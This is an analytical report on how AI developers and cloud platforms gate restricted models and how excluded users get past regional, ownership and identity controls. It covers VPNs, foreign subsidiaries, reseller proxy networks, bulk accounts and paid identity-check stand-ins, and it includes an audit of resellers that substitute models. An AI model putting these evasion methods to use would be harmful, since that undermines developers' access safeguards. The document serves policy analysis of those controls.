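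Google Cloud has a similar arrangement. It may process a request sent to its global endpoint in any region that supports the model, while a multi-region endpoint keeps the data within one broad area, such as the United States. A customer that must keep data in one place can block the global endpoint for its whole organisation. This protects the customer from employees' mistakes but doesn't verify who the employees are.

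On Microsoft's platform, the location of a customer's project doesn't determine where the model processes data. Microsoft lets customers create a project for Claude models in Sweden, but it offered only global or US processing for the models themselves. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Anthropic listed European processing on Foundry only as coming in 2026, without a date. InfoQ quoted an IT architect in cancer care who needed a guarantee of processing in the EU and had received no answer.

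Microsoft applies a location rule to the customer, separate from any condition on where the model is hosted. To use Claude, a company needs a paid subscription with a billing account in a country where Anthropic sells the models. A billing address is easier to arrange than a change of owner, which matters for Chinese companies with subsidiaries abroad.

A sovereign cloud is a set of data centres separate from the provider's ordinary regions, often with its own staff and legal entity, designed to keep data under one government's jurisdiction. AWS runs one for Europe. In the United States, AWS GovCloud serves government agencies and others with sensitive work, and AWS says that US citizens operate it. Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available in GovCloud on 30 November 2026. Approved customers may use it on data covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for military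 technology.

GovCloud's location and staffing make it harder for a foreign government to get at the data. An agency must still pass Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and meet additional eligibility requirements, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The account owner or an administrator applies on behalf of the security team. AWS also requires customers to enable another company's model in both their GovCloud account and the commercial account linked to it.

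### How Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry compare

All three large clouds have offered Mythos models to approved customers. In *Claude Mythos Preview*, Gerstenhaber (2026) announced Google's private preview for selected customers in Project Glasswing on 7 April, the same day Amazon announced its own. Google offers the model on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Microsoft's *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)* gives the most detail of the three about terms and data handling. For Mythos 5.2, Microsoft (2026) directed customers to Anthropic's verification programmes and asked them to confirm eligibility with their Microsoft account team.

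| Restricted Claude models | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a customer gets access | Mythos Preview: AWS contacted listed organisations. Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud: the account owner applies to Anthropic | Mythos Preview: selection under Project Glasswing | Mythos 5.2: the customer applies to Anthropic and confirms access with Microsoft |
| Who approves | Anthropic | Anthropic for Glasswing; Google's own role is unclear | Anthropic |
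| Hosting regions | Northern Virginia for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5; GovCloud (US) for Mythos 5.2 | None named in the announcement | Mythos Preview: processing on several continents, storage in the US |
| Which terms apply | The developer's licence and AWS's service terms | None named in the announcement | Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy |
| Who monitors for abuse | AWS | Not covered in the announcement | Probably Anthropic, which operates Claude on Foundry |
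| What the developer sees | No prompts or answers | Not covered in the announcement | Prompts and answers pass through a service it operates |

Amazon offered Mythos Preview only in Virginia, more likely because of limited capacity or the ordinary caution of a preview than as a safety measure. Microsoft's catalogue allowed processing for the same model in the United States, Europe, Asia and Australia. Anthropic probably would not have agreed to that if keeping the model in Virginia had been important for security.

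The platforms differ most in who runs the model. Amazon runs the models on Bedrock, in accounts the developer can't enter. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that Anthropic sells and operates the Claude models on Foundry and processes customers' prompts and answers. Customers there can choose between Microsoft's Azure cloud and Anthropic's own infrastructure, but Anthropic operates the model even on Azure, according to its announcement *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. The title of Anthropic's guide to Google's version, *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, suggests an arrangement closer to Amazon's.

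Anthropic therefore has a good chance of connecting the parts of an attack split between Foundry and Anthropic's own interface. If the attacker uses Bedrock for one part, Anthropic doesn't see that part.

### What a catalogue entry shows

Cloud companies publish a page for each model, often called a model card or catalogue entry. They write these pages for developers who already have access, and the pages are an unreliable guide to who can use a model.

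Microsoft's catalogue entry for Mythos 5 lists the model's lifecycle stage as "Generally available (GA)", which normally means that any customer can buy a product. The same entry describes a gated research preview and a "small vetted group of partners". Both can be true if the label refers to the software's maturity rather than to who may use it, but a reader who saw only the label would conclude that Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to everyone.

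A documentation page for a model also doesn't show that the model is available in a particular region. The documentation site for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud has a page on Mythos 5, complete with sample code, but the page lists Northern Virginia as the only region that serves the model. A European agency that found the page still couldn't run the model in the European cloud. Amazon appears to reuse its general documentation on the European site, and a notice at the top of the page warns that services may vary by region.

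An error message doesn't prove that a customer is excluded from a restricted model. Bedrock refuses requests even to Fable 5, a public model, until the customer changes the retention setting, which takes one command. It also refuses requests when the customer lacks a Marketplace permission. A reporter or researcher who wants to know whether an organisation has access to a restricted model needs the result of a call from that organisation's account, or a statement from the developer. A successful call proves only that the account has access in that region on that day.

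The pages also go out of date. AWS still asks Mythos 5 customers to permit data sharing with Anthropic, although Bedrock no longer shares data with the company. The list of models whose traffic Amazon keeps for abuse detection includes Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and most OpenAI models but no Mythos model, so it is less clear how Amazon monitors the restricted model than the public one.

### Who is responsible for what

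The developer decides who may use a restricted model, and the cloud platform implements that decision. On Bedrock, Anthropic selects or verifies the organisation, sets the licence terms and decides which customers qualify for zero data retention. Amazon handles the accounts and payments, runs the model, keeps the records and suspends customers who break the rules. The customer controls its own users and credentials.

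Monitoring is the duty that the cloud platform and the model's developer are most likely to leave to each other. In June 2026, Amazon began requiring Fable 5 and Mythos 5 customers to share their data with Anthropic. For earlier models, this data had stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Amazon now does the review for the Fable models itself, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access.

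This arrangement protects customers' secrets, and banks and hospitals have good reasons to want it. It also means that Anthropic can't look at the records to see how well Amazon meets the safety requirement Anthropic sets. Amazon's reviewers may know a lot about cloud fraud but less about what a dangerous request to a Mythos model looks like. Anthropic could make up for some of this with audits, summary statistics or training for the reviewers. Amazon's public pages on abuse detection and retention don't describe any of these.

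In those pages, AWS also doesn't commit to telling the developer when it suspends a customer. A private agreement may well require AWS to notify Anthropic. Without one, a company that loses access to Mythos on Bedrock could remain an approved customer on Foundry, where Microsoft would have no reason to doubt it.

Foundry has a different weakness. Anthropic operates the model and can apply its own monitoring, but Microsoft holds the subscription and billing details. To link a suspicious prompt to a person, Anthropic may need Microsoft's help, and Microsoft may in turn need the customer's. Microsoft requires data retention for Mythos 5.2, so investigators should at least have some records to examine.

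### Several gates for one model

When a model is sold through several platforms, a determined customer will use the one where access is easiest to get. Conditions can differ widely between platforms, as they did when GPT-6 Astra was released in autumn 2026. Microsoft began offering the model through its own Limited Access Program. Amazon made it generally available on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Google began six weeks later with an invitation-only preview.

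OpenAI announced its partnership with Google Cloud on 21 October, which was possible because its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft had ended in April. The limited preview covered GPT-6 Astra and two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) reports that approved companies could use the models for development and internal testing but not in products for their own customers. OpenAI expected to make them generally available within weeks but gave no date.

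Google said that prompts and answers would stay within boundaries the customer had chosen and that it wouldn't use them to train models. According to Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026), an option for zero data retention was still only planned. Customers would pay through Google Cloud Marketplace, and their use would count towards spending they had already promised Google. These terms matter to corporate buyers, but none of them concerns misuse.

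Google's preview required an invitation and barred companies from putting the models into production. It achieved almost nothing as a safety restriction, because a company without an invitation could use Astra on Bedrock the same afternoon. The ban on production use is also hard to enforce technically, since a request from a test program can be identical to one from a finished product. Google probably ran the preview to test a new service on a few customers before selling it to all of them. Cloud platforms use "preview", "limited access" and "gated" both for this kind of trial and for restrictions on dangerous models, so customers can't tell which one applies from the label alone.

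Mythos is less exposed to this problem because Anthropic alone decides which customers to admit. A company that fails Anthropic's verification shouldn't be able to get Mythos 5.2 from Microsoft or Amazon instead. The platforms differ after admission, in which credentials a customer may use and who reads its traffic. An intruder with stolen credentials for an approved company's accounts on two platforms would do best to use the one where a copied key still works and the reviewers know least about the model.

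## Do country and ownership rules keep excluded companies out?

Developers vet customers individually only for their most restricted models, but they exclude some countries from almost everything they sell. Anthropic publishes a list of supported countries, which leaves out China, Russia and Iran. Its commercial terms require business customers and their users to follow its supported-countries policy. How well such a rule works depends on whether the developer checks where the user is, where the customer is registered, or who owns the customer. All three kinds of rule are called "regional" restrictions, but a company with offices abroad can satisfy one and break another.

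### Location, registration and ownership

Providers usually infer a user's location from their internet address, which is easy to disguise. A virtual private network (VPN) routes traffic through a computer in another country, so someone in Beijing can appear to be in Tokyo.

A registration test is based on the country where the customer is incorporated or has its billing account. A company can prove this with ordinary documents. An excluded company can also pass the test without lying, by setting up a subsidiary in a supported country.

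An ownership test depends on who controls the customer. It is the hardest test to apply because the developer may have to trace shareholdings through several companies in countries with different disclosure rules.

Suppose a shipping software company registered in Hangzhou, China, wholly owns a subsidiary registered in Singapore. Each employs engineers in both cities. The AI model's developer supports Singapore but not China.

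| Who sends the request | Location test | Registration test | Ownership test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary's engineer in Singapore | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Subsidiary's engineer in Hangzhou | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Parent's engineer in Singapore | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Parent's engineer in Hangzhou | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The location test admits anyone in Singapore, including an engineer visiting from Hangzhou on business. The registration test admits the subsidiary's staff wherever they work. Only the ownership test treats the whole group the same way. But if the parent sold 51% of the subsidiary to an investor in Singapore, a rule based purely on majority ownership would admit the subsidiary, even though its engineers would still be writing the same software for the same colleagues. Under any of these tests, an engineer with access can email the model's answers to one without it.

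### Chinese customers on American clouds in 2024

In 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents posted on public Chinese databases over the previous year. It found that at least 11 Chinese institutions had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, in a report VOA published as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. Four of the institutions named AWS and dealt with it through Chinese intermediaries.

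Most of the purchases Reuters described were of computing power. Shenzhen University, for example, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account to use servers with Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from export to China. Sichuan University, by contrast, ordered 40 million tokens of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and a local company supplied them. A tender doesn't prove that a sale took place, however. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, advertised a plan to buy AWS services but later told Reuters it hadn't gone ahead.

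Buying access in this way did not break US export rules, which covered transfers of goods, software and technology but not their use over the cloud. The Commerce Department had proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the users of large AI models, but it had not finalised the rule.

The developers' own rules were stricter, at least on paper. OpenAI said that it didn't support its services in China, but that Azure's version of its models operated under Microsoft's policies. Microsoft didn't comment. A university that OpenAI would have turned away could therefore buy the same models from a local company with access to Azure.

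Amazon had advertised Claude to Chinese customers. In May 2024 Chu Ruisong, the president of AWS in Greater China, told a conference in Shanghai that Bedrock offered leading models, including Claude 3. Amazon's Chinese-language posts named a Chinese gaming firm, Source Technology, as a client using Claude. When Reuters asked about this, Amazon said Anthropic's licence prohibited access to Claude in China, whether directly or through Bedrock. It added a note to dozens of posts saying that some services weren't available in its Chinese cloud regions. It also removed several posts, including the one about Source Technology, without giving a reason.

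Source Technology may still have done nothing wrong. Anthropic told Reuters that it didn't allow anyone inside China to use Claude, but that a Chinese company's subsidiary in a supported region could use it. Anthropic's 2024 terms for Claude on Google's Vertex AI likewise limited customers and their users to supported countries and regions. An engineer at the hypothetical Singapore subsidiary would have been a legitimate customer that year. Source Technology didn't respond to Reuters, so it's unclear where its staff used the model.

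### Anthropic's ownership rule

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic stopped allowing subsidiaries controlled from unsupported countries to use its models. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation controlled through ownership from an unsupported country, wherever it operates. That includes entities more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries.

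The 50% figure is an example of control, not a definition of it, so a Chinese parent that holds 45% of a company's shares and appoints most of its board might also make that company ineligible. The announcement gives no method for applying the test to chains of ownership. If a Hangzhou company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company that owns 60% of a software firm, the Hangzhou company has an economic stake of only 36% in the software firm (0.6 × 0.6), but it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels. The software firm is presumably ineligible, since Anthropic's concern is control.

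Anthropic's main argument for the rule was that governments such as China's can legally require companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies can't easily refuse, wherever they operate and whatever their staff prefer. Capabilities bought in Singapore could then end up serving the Chinese military. Anthropic also feared that these companies would train their own models on Claude's answers and compete with "trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries. This concern is partly commercial, because Anthropic is one of those companies.

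The rule also cost Anthropic some business. An executive told the Financial Times that the effect on revenue would be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The executive had some reason to make the loss sound large. If the estimate means $100 million to $300 million a year, that is roughly 2% to 7% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts at nearly $4.6 billion.

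Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked for 15 years at international firms in China, expected Anthropic's rule to have a modest immediate commercial effect. In CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*, he pointed out that American AI companies already faced barriers in the Chinese market and that the affected groups had been choosing Chinese models anyway. He also called the rule the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company. The Decoder reported that it could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which all have large businesses abroad.

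Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement how it would find out who owned its customers, which is especially difficult when they buy through cloud platforms. Business Standard notes that Amazon and Google collect the payments for what Anthropic sells through their clouds, and by Reuters' calculation they received about 16 cents of every dollar. They have the best records of who is paying for these sales, but they lose a fee when they turn a customer away. Amazon and Google have also invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic, which gives them a reason to want its rules obeyed, but probably not much reason to look for hidden shareholders.

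### What the Financial Times found in July 2026

Ten months after Anthropic introduced the ownership rule, the Financial Times reported that staff at two of China's largest technology companies were using Claude. Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, had given employees corporate Claude accounts, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Employees reached the accounts through Ant's internal network, which connects to its Singapore-based entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, didn't provide access itself, but five employees said it had started letting engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions. The engineers used VPNs to reach Claude.

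The two companies got past different tests. Ant's accounts were linked to a company in a supported country, which in 2024 was enough for staff who worked there. The ownership rule should have ended that access, and Ant is a well-known company whose shareholders are known. Either Anthropic hadn't connected the accounts with Ant or it hadn't acted on the connection.

The engineer at ByteDance used a personal subscription, so Anthropic had no corporate customer whose owners it could trace, and the ownership test didn't apply. The VPN got the engineer past the location test. An identity check might catch an engineer like this, but Anthropic didn't ask every user for identification.

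Some Chinese companies used Claude through foreign subsidiaries on cloud platforms, including Microsoft's Azure, as Investing.com reported in *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). Microsoft's billing account rule depends on where the customer is registered, so a real subsidiary in Singapore can meet it without deceiving anyone.

Anthropic responded by looking for clues such as the time zone on a user's computer, and by targeting "transfer stations", which relay requests from China through accounts abroad. The time zone is a poor clue for the Singapore route because clocks in Singapore and China show the same time. Software can often distinguish them by the time zone's name, but users can change that in their settings.

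That month the Financial Times also reported on sales that needed no workaround. OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied advanced AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. The US Defense Department has put all three parent companies on its 1260H list, which names firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. Alibaba is challenging its listing in a US court as "arbitrary and capricious".

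These sales were legal. US export controls apply to named companies and places, and Singapore isn't a restricted place. The US government had by then restricted direct access to a few of the most capable models, but it hadn't banned Chinese-owned companies in general from using American AI. Both sets of findings involve large Chinese companies and Singapore, but only the use of Claude broke a rule.

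| Case | Under the law | Under the developer's terms |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary uses Claude in Singapore, 2024 | Lawful | Permitted |
| Ant staff use Claude through accounts linked to Singapore, 2026 | No breach of US or Chinese law, according to the Financial Times | Breach |
| ByteDance engineers use personal Claude subscriptions through VPNs, 2026 | No breach of US or Chinese law, according to the Financial Times | Breach |
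| Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent use OpenAI's and Google's services, 2026 | Lawful | Permitted |

The permitted sales considerably reduce what Anthropic can achieve alone. Tencent's Singapore unit can't use Claude, but it can buy a model from OpenAI or Google the same day. If the models are about equally capable, Anthropic's rule doesn't delay Tencent. The rule may do more to limit distillation, because copying Claude in particular requires Claude's answers.

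### The dispute over nationality and ownership

OpenAI disagrees with Anthropic's approach and told the Financial Times, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." It blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it says it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. This is somewhat reasonable, because a company that signs up under its own name leaves better records than one that uses a VPN to hide its identity, and a Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore mostly wants help with ordinary programming.

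In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and reported them to the US government. Its monitoring evidently detected suspicious use, but OpenAI could act only afterwards, and it can't take back answers that a customer has already collected.

"Nationality" is also a slightly misleading word for the disagreement, because Anthropic's rule applies to the owners of organisations. A Chinese citizen who works for a French bank in Paris can therefore use Claude. OpenAI's objection makes more sense for companies, because Anthropic excludes some of them based on where their owners are, whatever they intend to do with the model.

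Google relies mainly on its usage policies. It offers its AI tools in Singapore and Hong Kong but prohibits customers from using them for distillation. It told the Financial Times that geographical limits do little to stop a determined user, which is a fair reason to judge customers by what they do rather than where they are. But someone determined enough to disguise their location can also disguise distillation, for instance by dividing the work between many accounts, so Google needs good detection as much as Anthropic does.

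Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that export controls are the most effective tool for slowing China's AI progress, and that Chinese firms should not have access to the most advanced models wherever they log in. This is close to Anthropic's position, except that he would put it into law. A law would bind every American developer, so Tencent couldn't switch from Anthropic to OpenAI. It could also make ByteDance's expenses scheme an offence rather than just a breach of contract, and a large company with business in the United States would probably take that more seriously.

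Legislation wouldn't make the checks any easier, because officials would have to trace the same shareholders and would have the same trouble with VPNs. A published list such as 1260H is much simpler to apply than a shareholding test, but it leaves out most Chinese companies, and officials would have to update it as companies form new subsidiaries. American developers would also lose paying customers, some of whom would switch to Chinese competitors.

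Part of the disagreement comes from different aims. Excluding companies by ownership makes sense if the aim is to slow down a rival country's AI industry, because even a well-behaved customer strengthens that industry. Ownership is a much worse guide to who will use a model to hack a hospital, since most employees of Chinese companies don't intend to do so and a criminal can easily own a company in a supported country. The developers' commercial interests also matter. OpenAI and Google earn money from the sales they defend. Anthropic has already given up such customers, and it has pressed the US government for broader export controls on AI software, which would make its competitors do the same.

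### Russian companies after November 2026

Anthropic's revised Supported Regions Policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic had explained on 8 October that it was clarifying rules from the year before, as the-geek.ru's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* pointed out. Companies in Russia had never been eligible, but Russian media reported the revision as a new ban on employees of Russian companies, including those abroad.

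The new wording settles some doubtful cases. According to CNews' *Мы запрещаем вам все* (2026), an organisation registered or headquartered in an unsupported country can't use Claude, even when its employees work somewhere Anthropic supports. This clearly excludes the Hangzhou engineer on a business trip in the invented example. The policy also excludes organisations majority-controlled, directly or indirectly, by people or companies from unsupported countries. It covers Claude's website, programming tools and API, and Claude models sold through cloud platforms and authorised resellers.

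The policy treats any country or region missing from Anthropic's list as unsupported, according to a passage quoted in 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026). It therefore covers Belarus, China, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela as well as Russia. Using Claude while physically in an unsupported country or region is also still banned.

The rules are less clear for emigrants who own companies than for those who work for them. A Russian citizen who works for an independent local company in a supported country may use Claude, because citizenship alone doesn't disqualify a user. The same person might lose access if they owned the company. The 2025 announcement mentioned majority ownership by companies, whereas Russian press accounts of the 2026 policy include individual owners. CNews describes these owners as people "from" unsupported countries, while 72news.ru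 calls them citizens of those countries. If the rule applies to citizens, a software firm in Berlin could lose access because the Russian who founded it years ago still owns it.

Anthropic linked the stricter enforcement to its stock-market listing. Before going public, it wanted to exclude customers who broke the regional rules, according to Коммерсантъ's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*. Ведомости's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026) reports that Anthropic increased its checks in August and September, and that Russian users began to report mass blocking after identity checks in October. The company raised $81.3 billion in its share offering on 9 November, three days before the revised policy took effect.

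The listing prospectus also gives some idea of how many excluded customers had been getting in. Ведомости calculated from it that customers whom Anthropic later found in breach had provided 5% to 7% of its revenue between January and September 2026, or $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion. These customers were all over the world. Their breaches included unauthorised resale as well as use in unsupported countries, according to Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, so the figure can't be attributed to breaches of the ownership rule alone. Anthropic explained that finding and blocking offenders takes time, and that they keep paying in the meantime.

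In the year after Anthropic tightened its rules, at least 5% of revenue came from customers who weren't entitled to the service. The true share is probably higher, because this figure leaves out anyone Anthropic hadn't caught. The detected share is about as large as the share of revenue that Anthropic's executive had expected to lose to the ownership rule. The two figures cover different kinds of customer, but together they make it doubtful that by the autumn of 2026 the rule had removed most of the business it targeted.

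Estimates of what happened in Russia come from companies that sell AI services there and stand to gain if customers leave Claude. Ivan Kopylov, the technical lead at one of them, MWS AI, said that about 90% of active accounts of users in Russia had run into restrictions by 1 December. These restrictions ranged from a request for identification to a complete block, though some headlines wrongly reported that 90% of accounts had lost access. The figure leaves out Russians who live abroad. Kopylov also said that fewer than 5% of those asked to verify their identity had succeeded. If both numbers are right, and every restricted account faced either a block or an identity check, then at least 85% of active accounts had been blocked or hadn't passed the check.

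Both numbers could easily be too high. According to CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026), MWS AI relied on industry contacts, social media posts and a survey of paying users. People who lost an account are more likely to post about it than people who kept theirs. The estimate is also weak evidence about the ownership rule, since blocking began in October and a person in Moscow fails the location test regardless of who owns their employer.

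Users soon found ways round the identity checks. CNews reports a grey market in which intermediaries paid people from other former Soviet countries, including Kazakhstan, Armenia and Uzbekistan, to pass the check for someone else's account. The intermediaries looked for recruits on building sites and in factories. This makes a chatbot subscription expensive, so the checks probably deter casual users, but a company that needs Claude for its programmers may well consider it worth the money.

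Other Russian customers turned to Chinese models. According to internal figures from ArchiTech AI, reported by Sostav, Chinese models' share of requests on its multi-model platform rose from 15.4% in May 2026 to 38% in November. The figures cover only one platform, and a share can rise simply because requests to other models fall. But requests to non-Chinese models would have had to fall by about 70% to explain the whole change, so requests to Chinese models probably grew too.

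MWS AI said that more than half of its business contacts planned to use open-weight Chinese models more over the next three months and had begun preparing their own computers to run them. Alexander Danilov, who runs Nodul, a Russian platform for building AI agents, said that Russian companies had already been switching to Chinese models and that Anthropic's policy would only speed this up.

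## How much access is resold to people the developer excludes?

People a developer excludes can still buy access from someone it has admitted. A reseller proxy is an unauthorised intermediary that sells access to a model through accounts it controls. Chinese users call these services transfer stations, and some researchers call them shadow APIs. The buyer's program sends each request to the proxy's server, which forwards it to the developer under one of the proxy's accounts and passes back the answer. The developer can check the account and the server's address but has no contact with the person who wrote the request.

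Nobody has measured the whole trade, and the largest count is of relay servers. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) reports that Team Cymru, a security vendor, confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000. In one cluster of 304 relays in the United States, Team Cymru saw connections from over 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong, or about 13 per relay. If every relay had as many, 80,000 relays would serve about a million addresses.

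That estimate could easily be several times too high. The cluster may have been unusually busy, one address may use several relays, and some relays probably serve only a few of the operator's friends. On the other hand, a whole office can share one address. Nearly all of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two related open-source programs, so Team Cymru may have missed services that run other software.

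### Suppliers, operators and buyers

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a supply chain in which most participants never deal with each other directly and hardly anyone runs every stage. Suppliers acquire accounts in bulk, along with whatever the developer requires to open them. Operators run the proxy, take payment in yuan and spread customers' requests over a pool of accounts. The buyers include students, professors, individual programmers and companies, and some resell what they buy in smaller amounts.

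This is why banning an account rarely ends the supply. The operator moves its customers to other accounts in the pool and buys a replacement from a supplier, which the ban doesn't affect. Even if the developer shuts down the operator, the suppliers and buyers remain, and another operator can take over. Qian writes that a new proxy can be running within hours.

Bans cost the operator money. As an invented example, suppose an operator has 1,000 customers and pays $5 for each new account. If the developer bans 20 of its accounts a day, replacements cost $100 a day, or 10 cents per customer per day, which the operator can add to its prices. If an identity check raises the price of an account to $100, the same bans cost $2 per customer per day, and many students would probably stop buying. So bans and identity checks work best together, and even then they deter people mainly by raising the price.

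Becoming an operator is cheap. Mo Li, an operator, told China Newsweek that 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (about $280 to $700) was enough to start, because free software already handles forwarding, billing and user accounts (*这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？*, 2026). The magazine also mentions a factory worker who built a relay site by following a tutorial and took in thousands of yuan on a typical day.

### Claude at a tenth of the list price

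Qian reports that Chinese developers can buy access to Claude for as little as 10% of Anthropic's price. A more usual rate is 1 yuan for tokens that Anthropic sells for $1, or about 14% of the list price. A year earlier, in *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, she found the same rate on Taobao, China's largest shopping site, and counted more than 50,000 transactions for the most popular seller.

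Operators can charge so little partly because they pay little themselves. Some use free trial credits or educational discounts, and others split a flat-rate subscription among many customers. If a $200 monthly plan allows use that would cost $2,000 at the per-token price, an operator that sells all of that use breaks even by charging 10% of the list price. Some accounts cost the operator almost nothing because someone opened them with a stolen card, though Qian couldn't establish how common this is.

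An operator can also cheat by substituting a cheaper model or overstating how many tokens the customer used. The third source of income is the customers' data. The operator's server handles every prompt and answer, and records of programmers solving real problems with Claude are good material for training another model. Several Chinese developers have claimed that the profit comes from the data. Qian treats the systematic sale of these records as unverified. A Shanghai criminal lawyer, Shao Shiwei, told China Newsweek that some people package conversations and sell them to model companies, but the magazine gave no example that anyone could check.

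Qian says in her footnotes that she based her profiles of the participants, and part of her account of how suppliers get past identity checks, on informal conversations. Readers can't tell how many people she spoke to or what those people stood to gain. The prices are better supported because sellers advertise them. China Newsweek quotes an advertisement for Claude at 7% of the official price, and Mo Li said that some competitors charged as little as 3%. He added that anyone whose costs are below a tenth of the official price is almost certainly using illicit methods. He has a reason to say this because he competes with those sellers, but the arithmetic supports his claim.

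Other resellers charge much more. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) found three well-established ones selling GPT-5 at 71%, 100% and 109% of OpenAI's price in December 2025. The audit didn't cover Claude prices, and Claude's flat-rate subscriptions may make it especially cheap to resell. Some resellers therefore probably do offer Claude at around 10% of the developer's price, but that figure shouldn't be taken as the market average. The real discount may also be smaller than it appears. If a reseller bills for twice as many tokens as the customer used, the customer effectively pays 20%, and if it substitutes a cheap model, there may be no discount.

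### What the CISPA audit found

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, tested whether resellers supply the models they advertise. They began with papers accepted in 2024 at two leading conferences, ICLR (machine learning) and ACL (language processing). Of 2,113 papers with public code, 92 had projects that called a language model through an API, and 21 of these (about 23%) had a reseller's address in their code. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the same addresses, which led to more projects and resellers, and repeated the search until they found nothing new.

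Seventeen reseller services appeared in the code of 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of the authors worked at institutions in places such as China where access to some models is restricted. The 23% figure is one of the few on resale with a known denominator. It covers only researchers who publish their code, at two conferences, so it can't be applied to companies or hobbyists, but it suggests that buying from a reseller was fairly ordinary for researchers.

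The researchers picked three of the 17 services for testing because they were popular and accessible and sold a wide range of models. They bought access to eight models from each: three from OpenAI, three from Google and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers call each of the 24 combinations of service and model an endpoint.

The researchers used a fingerprinting tool to identify the model behind each endpoint. The tool sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. An endpoint failed if its answers were closest to those of a model other than the one advertised. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed. Another three matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from those of its official version. The researchers also tested the tool on six endpoints they had set up themselves with known models. It wrongly failed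 an endpoint running the advertised model 3% of the time and missed a substitute 5% of the time. At a 3% error rate, about one of the 11 failures would be a mistake.

The table counts endpoints by which model their fingerprint matched, so the 45.83% is a share of endpoints, not the share of resold access that is fake.

| Sold as a model from | Endpoints | Matched the advertised model | Matched another model from the same developer | Matched another developer's model |
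|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Google | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 24 | 13 | 7 | 4 |

Customers in China hardly need a proxy to use DeepSeek's models, which are Chinese. Of the 18 endpoints sold as OpenAI or Google models, 15 matched a model from the right developer. Four of those 15 were the wrong model, but each was larger or newer than the one ordered. If the fingerprints are right, five in six of these endpoints gave customers access to models from a developer that excludes them.

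The other three matched small open-weight models from Chinese developers. Two of these had been sold as GPT-5, OpenAI's most capable model in the test, so only one of the three services sold as GPT-5 seems to have supplied it. Buyers who got a free Chinese model instead did not gain access to GPT-5, so their purchases are not evidence that the restrictions failed.

Even those two results are uncertain. On competition mathematics problems, the supposed GPT-5 endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official version. A model as small as the one the fingerprint matched should have done far worse. The service might have sent some requests to GPT-5 and others to the small model, or the fingerprint might be wrong. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a conclusion about the model's identity but doesn't prove it.

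The audit's best-known result comes from a test on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own interface and about 37% through each of the three resellers the researchers tested. The fingerprint at all three matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers suspect that the resellers supplied the real model but switched off or cut back its reasoning to save money. The three scores are so close that the resellers may have had a common supplier, though the researchers couldn't trace one. Qian mistakenly cites the result as evidence of swapped models, and also wrongly says that the researchers audited all 17 services.

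So a buyer can get the right model without its full capabilities. For someone who wants to misuse a frontier model, losing its reasoning could matter more than a mismatch in the model's name. Buyers may not avoid this by paying more, since higher prices didn't predict better results in the audit. With only 24 endpoints, though, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

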